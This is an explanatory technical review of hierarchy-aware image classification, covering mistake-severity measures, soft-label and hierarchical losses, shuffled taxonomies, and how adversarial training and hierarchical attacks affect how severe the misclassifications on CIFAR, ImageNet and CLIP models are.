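$$d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{\max(\delta^\top u,\,0)}{\tfrac12\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2}$$

The numerator is the distance that $\delta$ covers in the direction of $\tilde x$, and movement away from $\tilde x$ counts as zero. A threat of 1 means the image has moved halfway towards an example of another class. Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 kinds of image corruption at five strengths each. Unlike the l-infinity norm, it could distinguish most of these corruptions, which leave the true class unchanged, from changes that turn one image into an image of a different class.

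The weighted version, PD-W, multiplies the denominator by a number $W(y,c)$ between 0 and 1, which is the relative WordNet distance between the image's class $y$ and the other class $c$:

$$d_{\text{PD-W}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{\max(\delta^\top u,\,0)}{\tfrac12\,W(y,c)\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2}$$

Suppose a rose picture lies 20 units from both a tulip picture and a bus picture, in perpendicular directions, and no other example matters. A perturbation of 5 units towards either has a PD threat of 0.5. If $W$ is 1/3 for tulip and 1 for bus, the PD-W threat is 1.5 towards the tulip and 0.5 towards the bus. With a limit of 1, the attacker may make the change towards the bus but not towards the tulip. The classifier therefore has to withstand larger changes towards unrelated classes than towards related ones, and it is penalized less for confusing a rose with a tulip than with a bus.

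Muthukumar and colleagues tried this on six ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks. They generated perturbations with AutoAttack at an l-infinity limit of 16/255, then pulled them back within the PD or PD-W limit. The strongest network classified 25% of images correctly without the additional limit, 32% with PD and 31% with PD-W. For all six networks, the PD and PD-W figures differed by at most one percentage point. Muthukumar and colleagues call this small difference surprising and take it to mean that the networks can't tell distant classes apart under attack.

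The figures don't support that reading well. PD-W is never smaller than PD, so the PD limit permits every perturbation that the PD-W limit does. Accuracy against the worst permitted perturbation must therefore be at least as high under PD-W as under PD. Three of the six networks scored lower under PD-W, which suggests that the attack missed some successful perturbations. AutoAttack had searched without using either limit, and Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to their measure would often give a more accurate and more pessimistic result. An attack that searched directly for permitted changes towards distant classes would better test whether the WordNet weights make any difference.

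## What happens when training imposes class relations that the images do not show?

Researchers can use a class hierarchy to train a network as well as to score its mistakes, by penalizing severe mistakes more than mild ones. Bertinetto and colleagues did this in two ways, then repeated the training with a randomly shuffled hierarchy. The shuffled hierarchy worked much worse than the real one, which suggests that training cannot teach a network every relation between classes.

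### Discounting the fine distinctions

Hierarchical cross-entropy, or HXE, treats classification as a series of choices on the way down the tree. In the toy taxonomy used earlier, the answer "rose" amounts to choosing "living thing" among all things, "flower" among living things and "rose" among flowers. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of these choices:

$$p(C)=\prod_{l=0}^{m-1}p\big(C^{(l)}\mid C^{(l+1)}\big)$$

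Here $C^{(0)}$ is the class itself, $C^{(1)}$ its parent and $C^{(m)}$ the root. We can compute these conditional probabilities from the outputs of an ordinary network. For example, the probability of "flower" given "living thing" is the total probability of all flowers divided by the total for all living things.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so ordinary cross-entropy adds up one penalty for each choice. HXE gives each penalty a weight that shrinks with the number of links $k_l$ between the root and node $C^{(l)}$:

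$$L_{\text{HXE}}=-\sum_{l=0}^{m-1}e^{-\alpha k_l}\,\log p\big(C^{(l)}\mid C^{(l+1)}\big)$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary cross-entropy, and a larger $\alpha$ discounts the deeper choices more. Suppose a network gives "rose" a probability of 0.6 for a picture of a rose. The ordinary loss is 0.51 regardless of which classes get the other 0.4. With $\alpha=0.5$, HXE is 0.11 if the 0.4 goes to "tulip", which separates from "rose" only at the last choice, and 0.31 if it goes to "bus", which separates at the first.

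### Labels that fade with distance

The other method keeps the ordinary loss and changes the label. A soft label gives every class $A$ some probability, which decays exponentially with its distance from the true class $C$:

$$y_A(C)=\frac{e^{-\beta d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta d(B,C)}}$$

The distance $d$ is the LCA height of the two classes divided by the height of the whole tree, which is 3 in the toy taxonomy. For a picture of a rose, the labels are:

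| Class | LCA height | Label with β = 5 | Label with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0 | 0.785 | 0.963 |
| Tulip | 1 | 0.148 | 0.034 |
| Deer, wolf (each) | 2 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Forest, bus (each) | 3 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |

A very large $\beta$ gives the usual label, with all the probability on "rose", and $\beta=0$ spreads the probability evenly across the classes. Bertinetto and colleagues suggest that a soft label of this kind could represent the doubt of a person labelling similar-looking classes.

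In a large tree, the distant classes together get much more of the label because there are so many of them. With the 608 classes of tieredImageNet-H and $\beta=5$, each of the 607 wrong classes gets at least $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of the true class's weight. Together they get at least four times the true class's weight, which leaves the true class with less than 20% of the label.

This probably explains a side effect that Karthik and colleagues found when they measured the average gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy. On tieredImageNet-H, the gap was 1.6 percentage points for ordinary training and 59 points for soft labels with $\beta=5$. A network that has learned such labels is often right while giving its answer a low probability. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards reduced the gap to 11 points. HXE with $\alpha=0.5$ had a gap of 4 points before any rescaling.

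### Results on real hierarchies

Bertinetto and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained to classify ImageNet, on tieredImageNet-H, which has a WordNet tree of height 13, and on iNaturalist-19, which has a biological taxonomy.

| Dataset and training | Error rate | Mean LCA height over mistakes | Mean LCA height over all images | Mean LCA height of the top 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **tieredImageNet-H** | | | | |
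| Ordinary | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 | 7.05 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 | 6.14 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.29% | 6.62 | 2.47 | 6.26 |
| **iNaturalist-19** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 44.04% | 2.43 | 1.07 | 2.87 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 52.06% | 2.16 | 1.13 | 2.30 |
| Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.54% | 2.10 | 1.16 | 1.99 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 44.00% | 2.35 | 1.03 | 2.29 |

The strong settings made the average mistake milder but caused more mistakes. On tieredImageNet-H, the lower average for soft labels may only reflect a familiar flaw in scores averaged over mistakes, which is that adding milder mistakes lowers them. The totals would be the same if the network had kept all its old mistakes and added 57 milder ones per 1,000 images, with a mean height of 4.7.

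On iNaturalist-19, some of the improvement was real, as it was in the figures from Garg and colleagues. Soft labels with $\beta=10$ added 115 mistakes per 1,000 images but raised the sum of the heights by only about 96. Every mistake has a height of at least 1, so the sum would have risen by at least 115 if the total height of the other mistakes had not fallen.

The trade-off arises because both methods reduce the penalty for confusing closely related classes. For a class 13 links below the root, HXE with $\alpha=0.5$ gives the last choice on the path to that class about 1/400 of the weight of the first. Closely related classes usually look alike, so training gives the least weight to the distinctions that are hardest to learn.

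On iNaturalist-19, mildly softened labels ($\beta=30$) left the error rate unchanged, made mistakes slightly less severe and brought the top 20 predicted classes much closer to the true class in the hierarchy. The same setting changed almost nothing on tieredImageNet-H.

### The shuffled hierarchy

In both datasets the hierarchy largely agrees with appearance, so a network that learns only what things look like follows the hierarchy to some extent. To find out how much this matters, Bertinetto and colleagues randomised the nodes of each tree and retrained the networks. They also used the randomised tree to score the mistakes, so a network could do well by learning the arbitrary relations.

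The hierarchical scores became much worse on both datasets, and Bertinetto and colleagues call the extent of the decline remarkable. They conclude that people may want to impose relations that suit an application, but the data may limit how well this works. Yet for several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the networks had a lower error rate with the random tree than with the real one.

They attribute this to the visual features that closely related examples inevitably share, because shared features lead to shared responses. A network easily learns to respond alike to a rose and a tulip, which activate many of the same features, but a rose and a bus have few features in common on which to build a shared response. They cite *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* in support, which found that networks have more difficulty learning random labels for real images than for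 random images. They suspect that the random tree lowered the error rate because it allowed the network to exploit accidental correlations that would generalise badly.

The explanation is plausible, but the decline in the scores is weaker evidence for it than it seems. If "tulip" and "bus" are swapped in the toy taxonomy, a network that always mistakes roses for tulips has a mean mistake height of 3 instead of 1, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Shuffling thus removes the agreement between the taxonomy and the network's mistakes that an ordinary network has without being trained on the taxonomy.

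*Hypernym Bias* (2025) shows how completely that agreement disappears. If an ordinary network classifies a share $p$ of images correctly, and a wrong answer lands in the right random group with probability $q$, its accuracy on the random groups should be

$$p+(1-p)\,q$$

This matched the measured accuracy well except at the start of training. An ordinary network's mistakes therefore fall into random groups only by chance. To measure the effect of training on a shuffled tree, one should compare the result with an ordinary network scored on the same shuffled tree, not with a network trained and scored on the real tree.

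There is also a simpler explanation for the lower error rate. With the real tree and $\beta=5$, the label for a rose gives "rose" about 5 times the probability of "tulip". After the swap, "rose" gets 148 times the probability of "tulip" but only 5 times that of "bus". The network must now separate the look-alikes clearly, while a weak preference between rose and bus is enough because their pictures are easy to tell apart. HXE has the same effect, since the choice between rose and tulip moves to the top of the tree, where it has the most weight. The random tree would then lower the error rate without any accidental correlations.

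Karthik and colleagues, who shuffled the classes at the bottom of the tree, warn that a network may make more mistakes if its training tree puts "cat" nearer to "person" than to "dog". They say their experiments confirm this. Their result is compatible with the previous finding, because a shuffled tree can harm accuracy less than the real one and still harm it more than using no tree.

### Could a network learn arbitrary groups if pushed harder?

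Soft labels still reward the network for telling a rose from a bus. Giving both classes the same label is a stronger intervention because it removes that reward. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) did this with CIFAR-10 in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*. They paired the ten classes without regard to meaning or appearance (airplane with dog and cat with ship, for example), gave each pair one label, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels.

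The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images. By the end of training, its features for airplanes and dogs had moved closer together than its features for classes in different pairs. So the images don't prevent a network from learning an arbitrary group, and in this respect the explanation of Bertinetto and colleagues is too strong.

But the two classes in each pair stayed separate, even after 1,000 passes through the training data. Airplanes, for example, remained closer to other airplanes than to dogs. Yang and colleagues split the features of each pair into two clusters without using the original labels, and trained a simple classifier on these clusters. It identified the ten original classes in new images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. Combining its answers into pairs would give at least the same accuracy on the five arbitrary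 groups, so the network had done more than memorise its training images.

The network thus seems to recognise airplanes and dogs separately and then assign both the same label. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) describes this as one of two strategies and concludes that the training data determine which one a network uses. The other strategy is to learn only features that all classes in a group share.

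Yang and colleagues found signs of both strategies in CIFAR-100. When they trained on its 20 official groups, bicycles and motorcycles became entangled in the features, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses and trains stayed apart from the bicycles. With 20 random groups, the original classes were much easier to separate. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to semantic similarity, but the entangled classes also look alike, so visual similarity could explain the result equally well. The result also comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ResNet and DenseNet networks kept the original classes within a pair apart, but VGG networks did not.

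If a network recognises each class first and adds the arbitrary relation afterwards, its mistakes needn't follow that relation. A network that has learned to associate roses with buses will probably still answer "rose" when it sees a tulip that looks like one, because the confusion happens before the learned association has any effect. This is a severe mistake on the shuffled tree, where tulips and roses are far apart. Training harder on the relation would strengthen the link between "rose" and "bus" without making the tulip look any less like a rose.

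The ranking of the other classes should be easier to control, since the network can place "bus" second whenever it recognises a rose. But Bertinetto and colleagues found that the top 20 classes also matched the tree less well after shuffling. Their networks started from ImageNet features and changed in small steps, so longer or more aggressive training might have improved the match.

### What later work changed

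Later methods lost less accuracy. Models trained with HAF, the method of Garg and colleagues, made far fewer mistakes at every level of the tieredImageNet-H tree than models trained with strong soft labels.

Models trained on images and text can use a class hierarchy without further training. CLIP can classify an image by choosing the class whose text description has the embedding closest to the image's. Liang and Davis (2025), in *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*, use the hierarchy to write better descriptions. For a cleaver, they ask a language model how it looks different from a letter opener, its neighbour in the hierarchy, and from a power tool, which is farther away. They also ask what "a cleaver (a type of knife)" looks like. They then average the embeddings of all the answers to represent the class.

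Averaged over five datasets, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 76.19% to 78.49% and lowered the mean height over mistakes from 2.48 to 2.43. Both measures improved, but the mistakes became only slightly milder. On ImageNet, the mean height over all images fell from 1.28 to 1.23, and about three fifths of that drop came from the model making fewer mistakes. When Liang and Davis used only comparisons between the closest neighbours, the average mistake on ImageNet became milder because the model made many more mild mistakes.

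The method depends on class relations that can be described by appearance, because CLIP's image features stay fixed and the questions mostly ask what things look like. An arbitrary hierarchy would produce questions about how a rose differs from a bus, and the answers wouldn't help tell a rose from a tulip. The phrase "a rose (a type of vehicle)" might also mislead the language model. Liang and Davis used only sensible hierarchies, so nobody knows how much a shuffled one would hurt.

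*What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?* (Shi, 2026) provides the closest test on modern features. Shi kept DINOv2 fixed and trained a small network on its features to place bird photographs near others of the same class, the same parent group and the same larger "supergroup". One version used a shuffled taxonomy with the same group sizes. The test birds came from classes and parent groups absent from training. The scores measure how highly related photographs rank when each photograph is used as a query, with 1 meaning that all related photographs come first. At the parent-group level, only matches from other classes count, and at the supergroup level, only matches from other parent groups count.

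| Relations used in training | Same class | Same parent group | Same supergroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| True taxonomy | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled taxonomy | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Training with the shuffled taxonomy lowered both group scores below those for class labels alone. Imposing false relations therefore changed the features and damaged true relations, even among birds the small network had never seen. Same-class retrieval was better with the shuffled taxonomy than with the true one, which resembles the lower error rate Bertinetto and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because Shi tried only one shuffle and trained the versions for different lengths of time.

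In *SEAL* (2025), a wrong hierarchy was far more harmful. The method sorts images into known and new classes, using broader groups as guidance. Replacing the true groups with random ones cut accuracy on CUB, a collection of 200 bird species, from 66.2% to 30.3%. When half the group labels were random, accuracy was 51.2%. The damage a false hierarchy does to recognition thus depends heavily on how the method uses it.

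Shi's scores use the true taxonomy and *SEAL*'s scores count correct classes, so neither experiment shows whether a modern model can learn the false relations. To test this, someone would have to score the model's mistakes on the shuffled tree, as Bertinetto and colleagues did with a ResNet-18, and compare them with an ordinary model's mistakes on the same tree.

### Clean images and attacked images

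All these experiments used unaltered images. Bertinetto and colleagues speculate that the tension between improving accuracy and making mistakes milder is related to the trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness, but they did not test their networks against adversarial attacks.

Arbitrary class relations could affect attacks differently from ordinary mistakes. An ordinary mistake usually starts with an image that resembles another class, but an attack can start with a rose that the network recognises well. Soft labels could then steer the attack towards the imposed class by making it the most probable wrong one. If a network had learned the labels from the swapped tree with $\beta=5$, it would assign "bus" 28 times the probability of "tulip" for a rose, and the pull towards "bus" at the start of the attack would be correspondingly stronger.

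The attack might then change the network's prediction from rose to bus, even though the network never confuses the two on clean images. The regrouped CIFAR-100 experiment by Abreu and colleagues, described later, tests a similar case. But labels alone don't decide the outcome, because the tulip boundary may still be much closer to the image in pixel space.

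## Does adversarial training make a classifier's mistakes less severe?

Adversarial training reduces the number of mistakes a network makes under attack, but in most of the experiments that allow a comparison, the remaining mistakes are more severe on average than those of an ordinary network. Severe mistakes under attack still become fewer in total. The training loss treats all wrong classes alike, so it does not favor milder mistakes. Abreu and colleagues noticed the higher average severity in 2022 while trying to make mistakes milder by choosing the targets of the attacks used in training.

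### Training attacks aimed at related classes

They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100. For each class $y$ they listed the five classes with the highest path similarity in WordNet, written $C(y)$ below. For every training image they drew a target $t$ at random from this list and ran a ten-step targeted attack with an l2 limit. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\,y)\big],\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t),\quad t\in C(y)$$

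In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker maximises the same loss that training minimises. A low training loss therefore limits the harm that any permitted perturbation can do, provided the attack finds the worst one. Here, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the target $t$, while training lowers the loss for the true class $y$. A low training loss then shows only that the network resists perturbations towards related classes.

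Abreu and colleagues wanted to bring related classes closer together in the network, but with the usual labels their training objective seems to push them further apart. Suppose an attack gives a rose some features of a tulip. The image is still labelled "rose", so the network learns not to predict "tulip" when it detects those features, and the boundary between the two classes moves away from the roses. A later untargeted attack is then less likely to make the network predict "tulip". Splitting the label equally between "rose" and "tulip" removes this problem, because it trains the network to treat the perturbed image as half of each.

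They compared six models:

| Model | Training images | l2 limit | Label of a perturbed image | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | none | none | 200 |
| Adversarially trained | Untargeted attack | 1 | True class | 200 |
| Low-epsilon semantic | Attack towards a related class | 1 | True class | 200 |
| High-epsilon semantic | Attack towards a related class | 2.5 | True class | 200 |
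| High-epsilon semantic, split labels | Attack towards a related class | 2.5 | Half true class, half target | 300 |
| Staged | As in the row above, then unaltered | 2.5, then none | Half true class, half target | 200, then 100 |

Epsilon, the limit on the size of the perturbation, was raised to 2.5 because attacks with the smaller limit often failed to reach their target classes early in training. If an attack fails to make the network classify a rose as a tulip, the network trains on a slightly altered rose labelled "rose" and learns little about tulips.

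Severity was measured by the mean path similarity between the true and predicted classes over all mistakes, and by the share of mistakes in which both classes belonged to the same one of CIFAR-100's 20 official groups. The two measures showed almost the same trends. On unaltered images, the standard model's mistakes were the mildest. The adversarially trained model's mistakes were considerably more severe, even when both models faced strong attacks. Neither semantic model with ordinary labels made milder mistakes than the adversarially trained model. Split labels helped slightly, but not enough to match the standard model. Only the staged model made milder mistakes than the standard model on highly perturbed images, with epsilon between 1.5 and 2.

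Abreu and colleagues also tested three of the models on CIFAR-100-C, which contains copies of the test images with 19 types of corruption, such as blur or altered contrast, at five strengths. The table shows the number of corruption types on which each model had the highest within-group share of mistakes.

| Corruption strength | Standard | Adversarially trained | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 11 | 0 | 8 |
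| Strongest | 4 | 6 | 9 |

At the highest strength, the staged model beat the standard model on 15 of the 19 types. If the two were equally good and the types were independent, a lead this large would occur about 1% of the time. But several types are similar kinds of blur or noise, so they aren't fully independent, and the comparison seems to rest on one trained copy of each model. Abreu and colleagues show severity only in charts, without the models' accuracies, so it is hard to judge how much the staged model's advantage matters.

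### Robust and non-robust features

To explain these results, Abreu and colleagues use a distinction from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by Ilyas and colleagues. A robust feature still helps to predict the class after an attacker has perturbed the image within the permitted limit. A non-robust feature helps on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it misleading. The outline of a rose is probably robust, since a small perturbation can't turn it into the outline of a bus. A faint pattern in the pixels, often invisible to people, might also predict "rose" correctly in new photographs, but an attacker can easily replace it with one that predicts "bus". A network trained in the ordinary way uses both kinds of feature, whereas adversarial training restricts it to robust ones.

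Contrary to what one might expect, Abreu and colleagues found that the standard model made milder mistakes than the adversarially trained one. The staged model sometimes did better than both. They suggest that staged training aligns related classes' non-robust features, which people can't see. When corruption ruins the robust features, the network can then rely on non-robust ones that still indicate a related class. Alternatively, non-robust features may be more closely tied to meaning than people had assumed, even without special training. This second hypothesis would explain why the standard model did better than the adversarially trained one, but not why the staged model sometimes did better than both.

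The fallback explanation fits corrupted images better than attacked ones, because an attacker changes the non-robust features first. Under attack, aligned features would instead have to help by making a related class the easiest one for the attacker to reach.

Testing either hypothesis would require separating robust from non-robust features. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) describes ResNet-18 networks trained on only one kind or the other, and finds that both kinds of network are much more accurate on some classes than on others. These results show how often each class is misclassified, but not how severe the mistakes are. Scoring the networks' wrong answers by how close they are in meaning to the correct class would test the second hypothesis directly. The distinction between robust and non-robust features is itself open to dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They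 Are Superposition* (2025) proposes an alternative account based on superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions to keep them separate.

### Simpler explanations

The staged model trained for 300 passes through the data and the standard model for 200. The comparison lacks a control model trained with 200 passes of untargeted adversarial training followed by 100 of standard training. If such a model did as well as the staged model, the related targets and split labels would be unnecessary.

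Leftover robustness could also explain the staged model's result. The final 100 passes probably removed much of the robustness gained earlier, but perhaps not all of it. An attack of a given size would then move an image a shorter distance in the staged model than in the standard one. The image might end up in a nearby, related class in the staged model but in a more distant class in the standard one. Comparing the models at equal error rates, instead of equal epsilon, would help rule this out.

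Different error rates complicate the other comparison as well. A separate study, *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021), found that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 0.3% of CIFAR-100 images correctly under an l2 attack of size 0.5. At sizes of 1.5 to 2, the standard model therefore presumably misclassifies almost every image, while the adversarially trained model still gets some right, so their mistakes cover different sets of images.

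The choice of targets may explain why the semantic models with ordinary labels failed. Ma and colleagues also tried targeted adversarial training, but with targets outside the true class's group. Their accuracies imply that 29% of mistakes under an untargeted l-infinity attack stayed within the group, compared with 21% for ordinary adversarial training. We would expect this if training against a target class pushes that class's boundary farther away. If so, aiming at related classes, as Abreu and colleagues did, should make severe mistakes more common.

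WordNet's choice of neighbours may have contributed too. Some neighbours, such as orchids and sunflowers, look different, so an attack limited to small changes will often fail to turn one into the other. Split labels can still reward the network for treating them alike, but their images share few features that it could use to do so.

### Fewer severe mistakes, but a larger share

Other researchers have concluded that adversarial training brings a network closer to the class hierarchy. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the attack moved animals to other animal classes fairly easily, but it almost never succeeded between animals and vehicles. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined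 19 published CIFAR-10 models, most of them robust, and found that their mistakes under attack were concentrated in a few pairs of classes. Tian and colleagues had also found that most confusions were between two animals or between two vehicles.

These findings conflict with those of Abreu and colleagues less than they seem to. Most of a robust network's mistakes can be between related classes even if that share is no higher than an ordinary network's. Also, an attack's success rate is calculated over all attacked images, while mistake severity is calculated over only the misclassified ones. Ma and colleagues report accuracies for both single classes and groups, which are enough to calculate both measures. The attacks in the table are untargeted, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 except in the last row, which uses an l2 limit of 0.5. The second row uses 25 of the CIFAR-100 classes in five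 groups.

| Dataset | Within-group share, unaltered: ordinary / adversarial training | Within-group share, attacked: ordinary / adversarial training | Group accuracy, attacked: ordinary / adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85% / 84% | 80% / 76% | 80% / 87% |
| 25 classes | 73% / 63% | 66% / 61% | 66% / 71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35% / 27% | 25% / 21% | 25% / 38% |
| CIFAR-100, l2 | 35% / 29% | 32% / 27% | 32% / 54% |

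In every row, adversarial training raised group accuracy under attack but lowered the share of mistakes that stayed within the group. On CIFAR-100 with the l-infinity attack, mistakes outside the group fell from about 7,500 to 6,200 in 10,000 images. Milder mistakes, those within the group, fell by a larger proportion, so the average mistake became more severe. The adversarially trained network is still the better choice for someone who wants few severe mistakes under attack.

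On unaltered images, the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network made about 1,460 more mistakes in 10,000 images than the ordinary network, and about 1,280 more mistakes outside the group. Lower accuracy does not always make mistakes more severe. Bertinetto and colleagues found that older, less accurate ImageNet networks made mistakes of about the same severity as newer ones. The increase in mistakes outside the group fits the second hypothesis of Abreu and colleagues, that adversarial training discards features which help to keep unrelated classes apart. But those features need not carry meaning, since unrelated classes usually look different too.

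The CIFAR-100 figures are inconsistent. Under attack, the within-group shares that Ma and colleagues print are slightly higher for adversarial training (39%) than for ordinary training (37%), but their accuracies imply shares of 21% and 25% respectively. The two sets of figures therefore can't come from the same networks under the same attack. The accuracies imply a lower share for adversarial training on all three datasets, and the printed shares for CIFAR-10 agree.

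Results on a larger hierarchy also suggest that adversarial training makes mistakes more severe. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on the 1,010 species of iNaturalist-19. As the training epsilon rose from 4/255 to 6/255 and 8/255, the mean LCA height over mistakes on unaltered images rose from 3.21 to 3.44 and 3.76. They followed the set-up of Bertinetto and colleagues, whose ordinary network had a mean of 2.43. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because other training settings also differed.

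The mean height for the same three networks barely changed under attack (3.20, 3.44 and 3.71). This is weak evidence about the attack's effect, because the networks made most of the averaged mistakes without it. The network with the smallest limit misclassified 69% of the images before the attack and 88% after it.

### Attacks that must leave the group

An untargeted attack can succeed by causing a mild mistake, so testing with one doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause a severe one. Ma and colleagues therefore define a hierarchical adversarial example as an image that the network classified correctly until a perturbation too small for people to notice changed its label to one outside the true class's group. If roses and tulips are both in the flower group, changing a rose's label to "bus" counts but changing it to "tulip" doesn't.

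To find such examples, they ran targeted PGD towards each class outside the group until one attempt succeeded. This can take 95 attacks per image on CIFAR-100, so they used only 1,000 test images. The ordinary network's group accuracy was 0% under these attacks, compared with 25% under untargeted attack. For the adversarially trained network, 200-step attacks lowered group accuracy from 37% to 24%.

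On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network resisted the worst-case attack on 72% of images. On the rest, either the attack could reach some class in the other group or the network was already wrong. This is at least partly compatible with the near-zero success rates between animals and vehicles mentioned above, because an attack may rarely reach any particular vehicle class but often reach at least one of the four.

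To defend against these attacks, Ma and colleagues split the classifier into a coarse network, which chooses the group, and a separate fine network for each group. They call the combination a hierarchical adversarially robust network, or HAR. If $z$ is the group that contains class $y$, then

$$P(y\mid x)=P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)$$

Each network is adversarially trained separately, and the probabilities are then multiplied. The coarse network can therefore specialise in telling groups of classes apart, which prevents severe mistakes.

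The final answer can still contradict the coarse network. Suppose the coarse network gives "flowers" a probability of 0.6 and "vehicles" 0.4. If the flower network gives "rose" 0.55 and "tulip" 0.45, while the vehicle network gives "bus" 0.9, the products are 0.33 for "rose", 0.27 for "tulip" and 0.36 for "bus". The answer is "bus", although "flowers" was the more probable group.

The next table shows the percentage of images that withstood the worst-case attack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and its perturbed copy.

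| Dataset | Training | Single network | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 72.0 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| 25 classes | Adversarial | 42.2 | 52.3 |
| 25 classes | TRADES | 48.0 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 24.0 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 28.8 | 28.9 |

The gains are substantial on the smaller datasets, but on CIFAR-100 they are four images and one image out of 1,000. On CIFAR-100, HAR also used 21 networks with about 103 million weights in total, compared with 26 million for the single network, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 58.6% to 48.5%. Ma and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the CIFAR-100 figures don't support that.

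The attack may also have missed some successful perturbations. When HAR's component networks had no adversarial training, 3.3% of images withstood the attack on the whole system, but none withstood an attack on the coarse network alone. For the adversarially trained versions, the attack on the whole system was stronger. Combining the two attacks could lower HAR's scores further, and on CIFAR-100 even a small drop would erase its advantage.

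An earlier design in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) also separated living from non-living CIFAR-10 classes before choosing the exact class. It was tested with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to images and can guarantee that small perturbations won't change the answer. The two-step design had higher certified accuracy than a single classifier for non-living classes (85.9% against 79.6% at the higher noise level). Certified accuracy doesn't depend on whether an attack finds the worst perturbation.

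Untargeted attacks can also make a poor defence look good. Ma and colleagues added a second loss term to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 that penalised probability assigned to classes outside the true group. Group accuracy rose from 84% to 87% under untargeted attack but fell from 77% to 22% under the worst-case attack. Abreu and colleagues tested their staged model only with untargeted attacks and natural corruptions, so its mistakes might not remain milder under an attack aimed at unrelated classes.

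### Learning the broad groups first

Jeanneret and colleagues kept a single network but changed the order in which it learned the classes. Their adversarial training starts with the broadest groups of the biological taxonomy and moves down level by level to species. When a group splits, each new class starts with a copy of the group's weights, so related classes begin close together.

With a perturbation limit of 4/255, this curriculum raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 11.1% to 12.2% and lowered the mean LCA height over mistakes from 3.25 to 3.01. On unaltered images, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 34.1% and the mean height fell from 3.25 to 2.98. The lower mean heights can't come from adding mild mistakes, because the total number of mistakes fell. Most of the improvement remained when new classes started with random weights, so the order of learning mattered more than copying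 weights.

Jeanneret and colleagues also designed attacks that use the taxonomy. One treats each broad group as a single class, represented by its highest-scoring member, and tries to move the image into another group. It succeeded less often than PGD, but the mistakes it caused were on average 0.86 to 1.67 levels higher in the tree. The curriculum also helped against these attacks, though the mean height of the mistakes fell by only about 0.16.

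### Superclass attacks on vision-language models

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to CLIP. Earlier defences fine-tune CLIP on attacks against the original, or base, classes. Dong and colleagues found that the defended models had poor robustness to attacks on superclasses, which are broader groups of base classes. For example, an attack on the superclass "equine" is meant to make the model mistake a horse for something other than a horse or zebra.

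The ImageNet superclasses come from WordNet, which sometimes groups classes that look quite different. For example, a taxi and a freight car share the parent "car". For the other datasets, ChatGPT-4o generated the hierarchies and people checked them.

In training, a single perturbation raises the loss at all levels of the hierarchy at once, with more weight on the finer levels. The method compares embeddings in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows very quickly away from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. Broad classes lie near the centre and specific ones near the edge. In the version used here, all points lie inside a ball of radius 1. For two points at the same distance $\eta$ from the centre and at an angle $\theta$ to each other, the hyperbolic distance is

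$$d=\operatorname{arccosh}\left(1+\frac{4\eta^2(1-\cos\theta)}{(1-\eta^2)^2}\right)$$

For two points at a right angle, $d$ grows from 1.68 at $\eta=0.5$ to 5.20 at $\eta=0.9$, while the straight-line distance grows only from 0.71 to 1.27. Specific classes near the edge can therefore be far apart even though their parents lie close together. To represent a superclass by images, Dong and colleagues average the embeddings of its members in this space, which gives a point nearer the centre.

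They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 15 datasets with an l-infinity perturbation limit of 1/255. The table gives average accuracies, with attacked images generated by AutoAttack. TeCoA is an earlier defence trained only on base classes, and "Euclidean" means the model uses ordinary distances.

| Model | Base classes, unaltered | Base classes, attacked | Superclasses, unaltered | Superclasses, attacked |
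|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 37.6% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
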